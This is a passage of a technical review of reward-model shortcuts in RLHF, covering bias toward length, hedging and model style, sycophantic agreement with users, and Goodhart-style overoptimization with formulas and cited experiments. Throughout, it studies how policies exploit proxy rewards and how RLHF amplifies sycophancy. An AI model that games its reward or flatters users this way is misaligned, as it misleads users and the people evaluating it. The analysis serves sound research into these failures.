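Fein and colleagues' removal method nearly eliminated the hedging penalty and reduced the length gap in every model, though only slightly in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test set, only from 70.1% to 69.3%, so that direction contained little information that the models needed for other judgements.

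Reward models also favoured some answers because of their position in a list of options. To reduce this bias, Fein and colleagues removed one direction for each position. On mathematics questions, this cut the standard deviation of accuracy across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points in DeBERTa but left it at about 7.7 in Skywork-Llama-8B.

Sycophancy, here meaning agreement with the user's suggested answer, was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model judged correctly on its own, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models scored the wrong answer higher in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement lowered this rate on some benchmarks, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions fell from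 36.5% to 16.0%. When the model had been wrong and the user was right, the rate at which it accepted the correction fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

The remaining bias is toward the styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in size, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. These correlations don't rule out that such responses are simply better.

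Another test measured how well a linear classifier could detect each bias in the activations before and after removing the direction the classifier used. For length, the AUC fell from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77, where 0.5 is chance. For sycophancy, the classifier had to distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, and its AUC was only 0.49–0.77 before removal. For model style, the AUC fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62. Style was harder to detect than length in most of the models, but removing one direction eliminated most of what the classifier could find. Fein and colleagues class style as resistant to linear removal partly because they expect it to be entangled with content and to vary by prompt.

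These features therefore differ in usefulness as well as simplicity. Length and hedging are easy to detect, and in these tests a reward model could do without them with little loss in performance. Agreement with the user is probably easy to detect too, but it is useful whenever the user is right. To tell good agreement from bad, a reward model has to detect whether the user is right, which is the complex feature. Sycophancy can therefore be a shortcut even though no single direction removes it. Model style fits the shortcut account least well, because it may consist of many weak features, each partly related to quality.

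### Model identity and recruitment waves

Reward models can also learn how a particular dataset was made. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model with about a billion parameters on 25 subsets of the same data. Each pair of responses was in 20 of the subsets. For every pair, they compared the probability the model gave the person's choice when the pair was in the training data and when it was not. A large difference means the model had memorized the pair, while a high probability in both cases means it could predict the choice from other pairs.

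One of their datasets, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs with responses from 21 language models. The reward models learned which of these language models people usually liked. They were much less accurate on unseen choices where a person had rejected a response from a popular model, though training on such pairs helped. Like length, model identity is reasonable evidence of quality, because some language models do write better responses, but it fails whenever a good model writes a bad response.

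The other dataset, Community, has 137,000 pairs, and a single language model wrote all the candidate responses at each turn. The reward models memorized the training choices of people with at most a secondary education, and did much worse on unseen choices by these people. Nearly all of them joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators designed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or in topics that would explain the result.

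In both datasets, the reward models predicted unseen choices well when the person had preferred the longer or more complex response, and had to memorize cases in which the person had not. In PRISM, the most strongly memorized pairs included some in which the preferred response was a single word. The models also predicted that people would prefer a response that did what they asked, and memorized the cases in which people preferred a refusal. Puli and colleagues' linear classifier showed the same pattern. A reward model can therefore be accurate on its training data and still rely on features such as length when it scores new responses.

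Verhoeven and colleagues also looked at pairs in which people had rated one response far above the other, which should be the easiest to judge. The reward models became very accurate on these pairs after training on them, but on unseen pairs they did little better when the rating gap was large than when it was small. They had apparently not learned what made the better response so much better. These results are associations rather than causal effects, and five runs without each pair give only a noisy estimate of how well a model generalizes to it. A larger model from the same family showed the same overall pattern.

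### Shortcut, taste, information or overcorrection?

A reward model that relies on length may be using a shortcut, but there are at least three other explanations. Annotators may value length for its own sake, longer answers may contain more information, or developers may have corrected for a preference for length so strongly that the model now prefers shorter answers. Comparing pairs of answers that vary length and information separately can help distinguish these explanations.

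| Explanation | Longer wording, same content | Longer answer with useful detail |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators value length | People and reward model favour it | People and reward model favour it |
| Length carries information | Neither favours it | People and reward model favour it |
| Shortcut | Reward model favours it, people don't | People and reward model favour it |
| Overcorrection | Reward model marks it down more than people do | Reward model may mark it down |

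Ordinary preference data consist largely of comparisons in which the longer answer also has more detail, and such comparisons cannot separate the first three explanations. Zhang and colleagues analysed human votes on a public comparison site and found that preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. This difference may arise because voters like length or because better models write longer responses.

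Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that longer answers are preferred because they contain more information. They divide the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and information mass, the amount of information it contains. GPT-4 compared altered versions of its own answers with the originals on 805 instructions, so a win rate of 50% means the change made no difference. Detailed versions won more than half of the time, and concise ones less than half. Versions that repeated the original three times were longer but added no information, and they also won less than half of the time, as did versions full of broad, unrelated details.

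GPT-4 therefore does not reward every kind of extra length, but these results don't establish whether the same is true of reward models. Hu and colleagues tested a language model acting as a judge, which may behave differently from a network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. A text repeated three times is also obviously defective, unlike a smoothly padded one. Finally, Hu and colleagues measure information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. This rises with word count, so it doesn't fully separate information from length.

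Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewrites are a better test, because both versions make the same points. The reward models favoured the longer version in most pairs, but people did not. If the models had copied a human taste for length, people should have preferred the longer version too, and if the models had rewarded information, they should have had little reason to choose it. The models could still have copied a human taste for length if the people who labelled the training data had different tastes from those who judged these pairs. No person labelled the pairs in RLCD, and its reward model still had a correlation of 0.67 with length, so human taste isn't necessary for such a correlation. Either a reward for information or a shortcut could explain it. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) also separates length from content, using some training pairs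 that differ in length with similar content and others that differ in content at similar length.

Overcorrection best explains the results for the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested, whose developers had curated the data to discourage verbosity. Rewarding length or information would not make a short wrong answer score higher than a long correct one. Mistakes that a language model might have introduced when it padded the answers are a less likely explanation. Removing a single direction recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the four models, and mistakes that differ from answer to answer would be unlikely to share one direction.

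A rule that favors shorter answers is as much a shortcut as one that favors longer answers if it works on curated data but fails elsewhere. The reversal suggests that networks have no fixed preference for long answers. They readily use length because it is available, and the training data determine whether it counts for or against a response. The results for emojis and bold text are consistent with this.

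All of this meets Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut. It is harder to say whether it also shows simplicity bias, because nobody knows how much an optimal classifier of human preferences would rely on length. The WebGPT results suggest that a reward model may use length mainly because it can learn little else. This explanation fits the newer models less well. They identified the correct plain answer in 75% to 85% of pairs, so they could often distinguish good answers from bad ones, but length still changed many of their rankings.

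## What does a policy do with a spurious feature as it moves further from its starting point?

Length and hedging still change many of the rankings that current reward models produce. The harm depends on how much a policy increases these features during optimization, which one can calculate exactly in a simple case. Gold reward eventually peaks and falls if more of a feature makes responses worse, but only rises more slowly if more of it does no harm.

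### Reweighting the reference policy

Written out in full, the optimal policy given earlier is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) under the reference policy. To see why no other policy does better, write r as β·log exp(r/β) and combine it with the logarithm inside the KL distance. For any policy π, the objective becomes

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

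The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive what this reweighting does to any bounded feature g of a response, such as whether it agrees with the user:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x).

When β is large, so that optimization is weak, the average value of a feature g changes by approximately Cov(g, r)/β, where r is the reward and the covariance is over the reference policy's responses. Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule, but weights responses by a power of their rank instead of an exponential of their reward. A feature therefore becomes more common if it tends to accompany high scores, whether or not the reward model uses it. A feature that never varies in the reference policy's responses does not change.

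### Features with a normal distribution

An illustration with normal distributions shows how fast the features change. Describe each response by a list of features f, such as quality, length and amount of formatting. Suppose that among the reference policy's responses these features are jointly normal, with mean zero and covariance matrix S, and that the proxy reward is a weighted sum w·f. The normal density is proportional to exp(−½ fᵀS⁻¹f). Multiplying it by exp(w·f/β) and completing the square gives another normal density with the same covariance and a new mean:

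mean = Sw/β, at a KL distance of wᵀSw/(2β²).

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the same formula for the mean in their examples. Eliminating β shows how the change depends on distance. The average of feature j moves by

ρ_j · s_j · √(2·KL),

where s_j is the feature's standard deviation in the reference policy and ρ_j is its correlation with the proxy reward. A feature with a correlation of 0.5 moves by one standard deviation at 2 nats, two at 8 nats and four at 32 nats.

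A feature's weight affects how far the policy moves it only by changing the feature's correlation with the reward. Suppose the reward model measures quality perfectly and gives length no weight, but length and quality have a correlation of 0.5. Optimization then increases length half as fast as quality, measured in standard deviations. Longer answers after training are therefore weak evidence that a reward model relies on length. For the same reason, removing the weight on one feature also changes how far the features correlated with it move.

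The proxy reward rises by its standard deviation times √(2·KL). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that no policy, however it is trained, can exceed this increase if the reward's tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's. If the tails are somewhat heavier, the upper bound has an extra term proportional to KL.

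### Harmful length and harmless length

The earlier toy example is the case of two independent features with variance 1, quality q and length l, where the proxy reward is q + b·l and the gold reward is q − c·l². Length is measured from its best value, which for now is also the reference policy's average. The formula for the shift in each feature then gives

gain in gold reward = √(2·KL/(1 + b²)) − 2c·b²·KL/(1 + b²).

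The first term is the gain from higher quality and the second is the loss from extra length. The gain grows as a square root, steeply at first and then more slowly, while the loss grows at a constant rate and eventually exceeds it. The slope is zero at the Goodhart limit given earlier, (1 + b²)/(8c²b⁴). Gao and colleagues fitted a curve with the same two terms to their best-of-n results.

With c = 0.5, the peak is at 10 nats when the length weight is 0.5 and at 136 nats when it is 0.25. The table compares the gains at four distances and includes a case in which extra length is harmless.

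| KL distance | Proxy reward, b = 0.5 | Gold reward, harmless length, b = 0.5 | Gold reward, harmful length, b = 0.5 | Gold reward, harmful length, b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 nats | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 nats | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 40 nats | 10.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| 136 nats | 18.4 | 14.8 | −12.4 | 8.0 |

Halving the reliance on length multiplies the limit by more than 13 because the harm grows with the square of the added length, which is proportional to b. Halving the reliance also quadruples the highest gain, from 2 to 8. In each harmful case, the policy loses its entire gain at four times the limit.

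When length is harmless (c = 0), the gold reward keeps rising with the square root of KL. With b = 0.5, the gold reward rises 80% as much as the proxy reward, and 89% as much as it would at the same KL if the reward model ignored length. Even with b = 3, the second figure is 32%. Harmless length is therefore a case of regressional Goodhart.

The limit for a given reward model also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy's answers are on average one standard deviation too short, extra length helps at first, and the limit for b = 0.5 rises from 10 to 22.5 nats. If they are one standard deviation too long, the limit falls to 2.5 nats.

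Mroueh also derives an upper bound on the gold reward that combines a square-root term with a negative term in KL. The negative term comes from assuming that the proxy overestimates the gold reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to KL, so the bound describes a fall in gold reward but doesn't explain it. A second result is that if the proxy is never wrong by more than ε on any response, the gold gain from best-of-n falls short of the proxy gain by at most 2ε. A large fall therefore requires large errors on the responses that optimization selects.

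### Proxies that leave something out

A reward model that leaves out length can also do harm. Suppose the reward model measures quality perfectly, as in the example above, quality and length are correlated at 0.5, and unusual length lowers the gold reward by as much as before. Optimizing for quality then lengthens the answers, nothing in the proxy counteracts this, and the gold reward peaks at 8 nats.

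*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general case of a proxy that omits some of what people value. In its model, the world has L attributes, and a person is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase forever. A system maximizes a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

Their first theorem is that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, which would increase its score.

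The second theorem gives the conditions under which this must leave the person worse off. Suppose that for every level of utility, however low, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. If some ignored attribute can also fall far enough, optimization eventually pushes utility below any chosen level. The proof starts from the state in the set for that level with the highest proxy score. Trading a little of the ignored attribute for one in the proxy raises the score further, so the resulting state must lie outside the set. A system that keeps approaching the best possible score must therefore leave the set. One sufficient condition is that benefits and costs add up separately across attributes and each attribute brings less benefit per unit of resources as it grows.

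Their example is a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which start at 3 each, while diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each and cannot go below zero. As the system raises revenue and engagement together at the expense of the other two, the proxy score keeps rising. Utility first rises from 18.8 to 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and the other two reach zero.

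Several assumptions limit what the theorem implies for reward models. It assumes unlimited optimization with no reference policy or KL penalty. It therefore shows that utility eventually falls, but not at what distance, and a small KL budget might end optimization well before then. The theorem also requires attributes to compete for something scarce, as detail and brevity compete for a reader's attention, but some attributes, such as correctness and politeness, hardly compete at all. Finally, the proxy must ignore some attributes completely, whereas a reward model scores the whole response and may give most attributes some weight.

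Complete omission may not be necessary, though. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can earn a large reward M by reaching a goal, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy wrongly gives M/20 to an intermediate state on the way, the best policy for the proxy stays there and never pursues the goal. The example depends on the agent moving repeatedly between states, which a policy that writes a single response does not do.

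Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to have the system hold the ignored attributes constant, so that every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. A KL penalty is a crude version of this, because it discourages all changes, including improvements. The second is to update the proxy regularly so that it contains the attributes that currently matter most. Each step then improves utility, provided the steps are small enough and the system doesn't waste resources. In RLHF, collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses plays a similar role.

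### Errors with heavy tails

So far, large errors have required a large KL distance. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that they can also occur at a small KL distance if the reward model sometimes makes extreme errors. They write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

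"Catastrophic Goodhart" has as its central theorem that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The proof uses a policy that makes responses scoring above a high threshold t more common, so that their total probability is C/t for some constant C. This raises the average score by about C or more. The KL divergence is roughly (C/t)·log(1/P), where P is the probability of a score above t under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. With an exponential tail, log(1/P) grows as fast as t, so the KL divergence levels off above zero.

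The table shows this for C = 10, so the policy in each row raises the average score by about 10 points or more. P is t⁻³ in the power-law case and e⁻ᵗ in the exponential case. The last column uses a different measure of distance, explained below.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, power law | KL, exponential | Rényi divergence, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
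| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 | 16.1 |

The result also applies to language models because the score depends only on the finished text. A policy can multiply the probability of each complete response by a factor that depends only on its score, which adds no further KL. If the gold reward has light tails, a policy with a KL distance near zero also has an average gold reward near the reference policy's. The policy then has an enormous proxy reward, but its responses are on average about as good as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

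Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit if the gold reward and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the gold reward has no upper limit. Independence matters because exp(r/β) then splits into one factor for the gold reward and another for the error, so the gold reward shifts just as it would if there were no error. This result generalizes the case of harmless length.

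An error that averages zero at every level of quality is not enough. In their counterexample, quality has a standard normal distribution. The error has a variance of 4 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality and is zero for all others. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre responses, because only those can receive a large error. (Kwa and colleagues give the average quality of the top scorers as zero in the limit. It works out at one standard deviation above the mean, which is still far from unlimited improvement.)

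They then checked the tails of two open reward models' score distributions. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. A smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens were also approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. A search for text that Starling would score as highly as possible found nothing useful to a policy. Producing the best result 1% of the time would move the policy 13.35 nats from its starting point and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so more extreme errors remain possible.

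The theorem proves that bad policies with a high score exist, but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely grow together. Developers can also respond by bounding the reward, although this could remove useful information if the true goal has heavy tails, as profits from trading stocks do.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence of order α greater than 1. This divergence depends on the average of (π/π_ref)^α under the reference policy, so it penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses much more than KL does. The last column of the table shows the Rényi divergence of order 2, which rises as the threshold rises, while KL falls. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the reward from growing without limit when its tails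 are sub-Weibull, a class that includes many heavy tails but not power laws. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model to stop overestimating unfamiliar responses. Policies optimized against the fine-tuned model did better without a KL penalty than with one.

If reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed error can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error and the gold reward are dependent, because a policy that seeks high errors also activates features that people dislike. The two-feature example supports this. Its error, the proxy minus the gold reward, is b·l + c·l², so the responses with the most extra length have both large errors and low gold rewards. The example meets every condition of the reassuring theorem except independence, yet its gold reward falls without limit. For a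 feature like length, this dependence seems a more likely cause of overoptimization than heavy tails.

### Where the Gaussian picture fails

As a policy moves away from the reference policy, each feature's average changes, per unit of 1/β, at a rate given by the feature's covariance with the proxy reward under the current policy. In the Gaussian example this covariance never changes, so each feature's average keeps moving in its original direction. In real text the covariance can shrink, grow or change sign.

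A bounded feature accounts for a shrinking share of the KL divergence as the policy moves further from the reference. Suppose that 20% of the reference policy's responses have headings, and that the reward model gives headings the 0.64-point bonus calculated earlier for structured responses. If headings are independent of everything else in the score, the optimal policy uses them in 32% of responses when β is 1 and 99% when β is 0.1. That share can't rise much further, and moving it from 20% to 100% adds only log 5, or 1.6 nats, of KL divergence. Any further divergence comes from other features. Length is also bounded, by the maximum that developers allow, and the Stack answers that Singhal and colleagues studied were close to that maximum before training began.

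Interactions between features can make the covariance grow. Suppose the reward model favours long answers with a lot of formatting and short answers with little, through a term g·l·h, where h is the amount of formatting. If l and h are independent standard normal features in the reference policy, neither covaries with this term. Their averages never change, but the optimized policy increasingly combines high values of both or low values of both. When g/β reaches 0.9, the KL distance is 3.4 nats and the variance of length is 5.3 times its original value. With c = 0.5, the added variance reduces the gold reward by 2.1 points, and a developer who tracked only average length would miss the change. At g/β = 1 the variance becomes infinite and the formula has no solution. Lamparth and colleagues impose a similar condition for rewards with squared terms. In practice, length and formatting are bounded,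 so the variance would stay finite.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the covariance can also change sign if a few responses with a feature score extremely well. Suppose that half of the reference policy's answers are padded. Plain answers all score 0.5 and padded ones score 0, except for one padded answer in a million that scores 5. At first, optimization reduces the share of padded answers, which falls to 27% at a KL distance of 0.16 nats. By 10 nats the share has risen to 78%, and nearly all of those padded answers are the kind that scores 5. A developer who examined 10,000 of the reference policy's answers would probably find only that padding lowers the score.

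The exact solution assumes that an optimizer can find such answers. Best-of-n will usually miss them unless n is around a million. Reinforcement learning can find them with fewer samples if intermediate answers score progressively higher, because each update makes the next one more likely. Without those intermediate answers, it may never find them.

The further a policy moves, the less the reward model could have learned about its answers, too. A policy at 136 nats, the limit calculated for a length weight of 0.25, could be giving only answers of a kind that the reference policy gives about once in 10⁵⁹ attempts. In the Gaussian example, its average quality would be 16 standard deviations above the reference policy's. No annotator has compared answers like these, so the training data gives no reason to assume that the length weight is still 0.25 for them.

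## What have experiments measured about the point where optimization starts to hurt?

In experiments, as in the Gaussian example, gold reward tends to rise with KL distance, peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues measured this in the most detail and fitted equations that can be used to calculate the Goodhart limit. Later studies changed the optimization method, the amount of preference data or the standard of quality. None of them varied how much a reward model relies on a spurious feature, so their results can locate the peak but can't show how much of the fall comes from length or style.

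### The fitted curves

The policy in most of Gao and colleagues' experiments had 1.2 billion parameters. It was first trained to imitate human-written answers to the prompts used for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The experiments used the same set of prompts. All the reward models, including the gold model, shared the GPT-3 architecture. After the runs, Gao and colleagues scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

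Their equations use d, the square root of the KL distance. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In both equations, α controls the early gains and β controls how quickly they shrink and turn into losses. Their values differ between the two methods and between reward models. The best-of-n equation has the same two terms as the Gaussian example. In the reinforcement learning equation, the loss grows only a little faster than the gain, so the decline is more gradual.

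Gao and colleagues tried several equations and kept the two that fitted and extrapolated best, rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning equation has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the starting policy. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix this, but that version extrapolated much worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n equation when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. In a harder test, they then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the equation predicted the gold reward well. They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning equation to larger distances, but they had chosen it after seeing such data. They found no satisfactory equation for the proxy reward, which rose faster at large distances than their fits predicted.

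### Calculating the peak

At the peak, the slope of the gold reward is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

d = α/(2β), KL = α²/(4β²) and R = α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so

d = exp(α/β − 1), KL = exp(2α/β − 2) and R = βd.

The table gives the peaks for some invented coefficients. In the second row for each method, β is 20% lower.

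| Method | α | β | d at the peak | Goodhart limit | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1.0 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.3 nats | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 1.0 | 0.16 | 3.1 | 9.8 nats | 1.56 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 20 nats | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.16 | 8.4 | 70 nats | 1.34 |

The lower β raises the limit by about half for best-of-n and by a factor of 3.5 for reinforcement learning. The limit for reinforcement learning depends exponentially on α/β, so a small error in β changes the predicted limit a lot. In the third row, an error of 5% in either direction would put the limit anywhere from 16 to 26 nats. Stopping at either of those distances would still lose less than 1% of the greatest possible gain, because the curve is so flat near its peak. The whole gain disappears much further out, at four times the limit for best-of-n and at e²,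 or about 7.4, times the limit for reinforcement learning.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β under both methods. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with size, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so the differences between reward models came down to β. With α fixed, a smaller β means a later and higher peak. (Gao and colleagues left out two even smaller reward models, which had learned almost nothing and did not fit the trend.)

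More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with reward model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data hardly helped. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss from 0.693, the chance level, to 0.686, and four passes lowered it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this.

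### What the coefficients might mean

Gao and colleagues interpret α and β using the types of Goodhart effect described earlier. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, and with regressional Goodhart alone the gold reward would too, but more slowly. They therefore use the difference between the proxy's slope and α to measure how much optimization goes into selecting noise. Features that accompany quality without causing it should have a similar effect to noise. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to failures outside the training distribution, such as rewarding length after it has stopped helping. On this reading, β falls with size because larger reward models are more robust.

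This is an interpretation of two fitted coefficients, since the experiments did not manipulate length or any other spurious feature. The coefficients also do not necessarily separate the two kinds of error. In the Gaussian example, relying on length reduces α, because part of the KL budget goes into longer answers, and also increases β if the extra length does harm.

The phrase "outside the training distribution" also needs qualifying for best-of-n, which chooses among responses from the same policy that wrote the responses in the training pairs. An answer selected at n = 1,000 is rare but still comes from the same distribution as the training responses.

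Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give an exact condition for best-of-n to decline, which does not mention a training distribution. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses whose score is higher than a share u of all responses to the prompt. The expected quality of the best of n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates on the highest scores, so V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. This means that over some range of scores, higher-scoring responses are worse on average.

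This can happen even when the noise is normally distributed, if the reward model's errors vary most for bad responses. The highest scores then go mainly to bad responses that the model happened to overrate greatly. In one such simulation by Gui and colleagues, the proxy had a ranking accuracy of 83%, yet quality peaked at n = 32 and had fallen by 0.6 standard deviations at n = 512. A reward model that overrates padding could produce the same pattern if the amount of padding varies most among weak answers. The cause of the decline therefore can't be inferred from a positive β.

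### Policy size, KL penalties and the choice of method

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy did not appear to exploit the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both. The results were similar with a much larger reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

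Policy size mattered more in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). The policies wrote short stories, and at each step a language model judge chose the better of two new ones. The policies learned from these choices by online direct preference optimization, which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. A separate judge with 32 billion parameters provided the gold ratings. When the training judge had 4 billion parameters and reasoned before its verdict, the gold rating peaked around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one. Two smaller policies peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher ratings, without this early peak.

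These results locate the peak by training step, not by KL distance, so they don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues' results. A larger policy might peak earlier because it moves further in each step, although Gao and colleagues' larger policy moved less. Raychev and colleagues also trained only one policy in each condition, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues turned the KL penalty off in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they varied it, the gold reward depended only on the KL distance the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, as if training had ended early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold reward, so the gap between them widened. They caution that this result may depend heavily on other training settings. If it holds more generally, a KL penalty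 can keep a policy from shifting too far towards long answers, but it doesn't make the policy improve in quality instead.

Training a new reward model partway through should help more. Suppose that developers do this k times, that α and β stay the same each time, and that the distances d add up. The gold reward in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning equation then becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

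The peak is k times as high and occurs at k times the distance d. The improvement comes entirely from β, so regressional errors remain. Gao and colleagues expect the equation to fail when k is large. It also assumes that the new labels correct the old error, which they would not if the annotators themselves liked padding.

KL distance is a poor basis for comparing optimization methods. It grows roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but only with the logarithm of n in best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning needed a larger increase in proxy reward to match the early gold-reward gains from best-of-n, but its gold reward peaked higher. A developer therefore can't measure a Goodhart limit with best-of-n, which takes little compute,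 and use it as the KL budget for reinforcement learning.

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They argue that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

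In their theory, each possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Any policy that learns from M comparisons then satisfies

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K part is the √(2K) limit from the Gaussian example. The other part comes from counting responses. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data carry no information about any other responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the bound.

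To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers to prompts from a public chat comparison site. They used 8,192 candidate answers for each of 128 new prompts, enough for best-of-n up to about 8 nats. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any n, then fitted a + b√(log M) to ten such values.

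The fit explained 99.2% of the variance for the smallest proxy, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. It explained 97% to 99% across all three proxy sizes, and about 95% to 96% in the runs with noisy labels, where a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. Reweighting the 8,192 answers to approximate the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem gave almost the same results.

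These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are weaker evidence for √(log M) in particular. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variance with exact labels, and with noisy labels it explained slightly more than √(log M) did. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better when the labels were exact. Under either formula, the returns to data are small. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

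The study provides less evidence about overoptimization. Each data point is the highest gold reward over all values of n, and Aouad and colleagues do not discuss whether gold reward fell at larger n. Their bound levels off once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), but it does not require a decline. A decline is impossible in their construction because the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the data, so gold reward equals proxy reward on average for any policy.

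Unlike such an estimate, a trained reward model scores responses that nobody compared, using features they share with responses in the training data. If it has learned to favour length, it will overrate long answers everywhere. The theory does not include features, so it cannot represent an error that every model makes by misreading the same feature. It describes what a policy loses when information about responses is missing. More comparisons always help in that case, but they would not remove a shortcut that works throughout the data.

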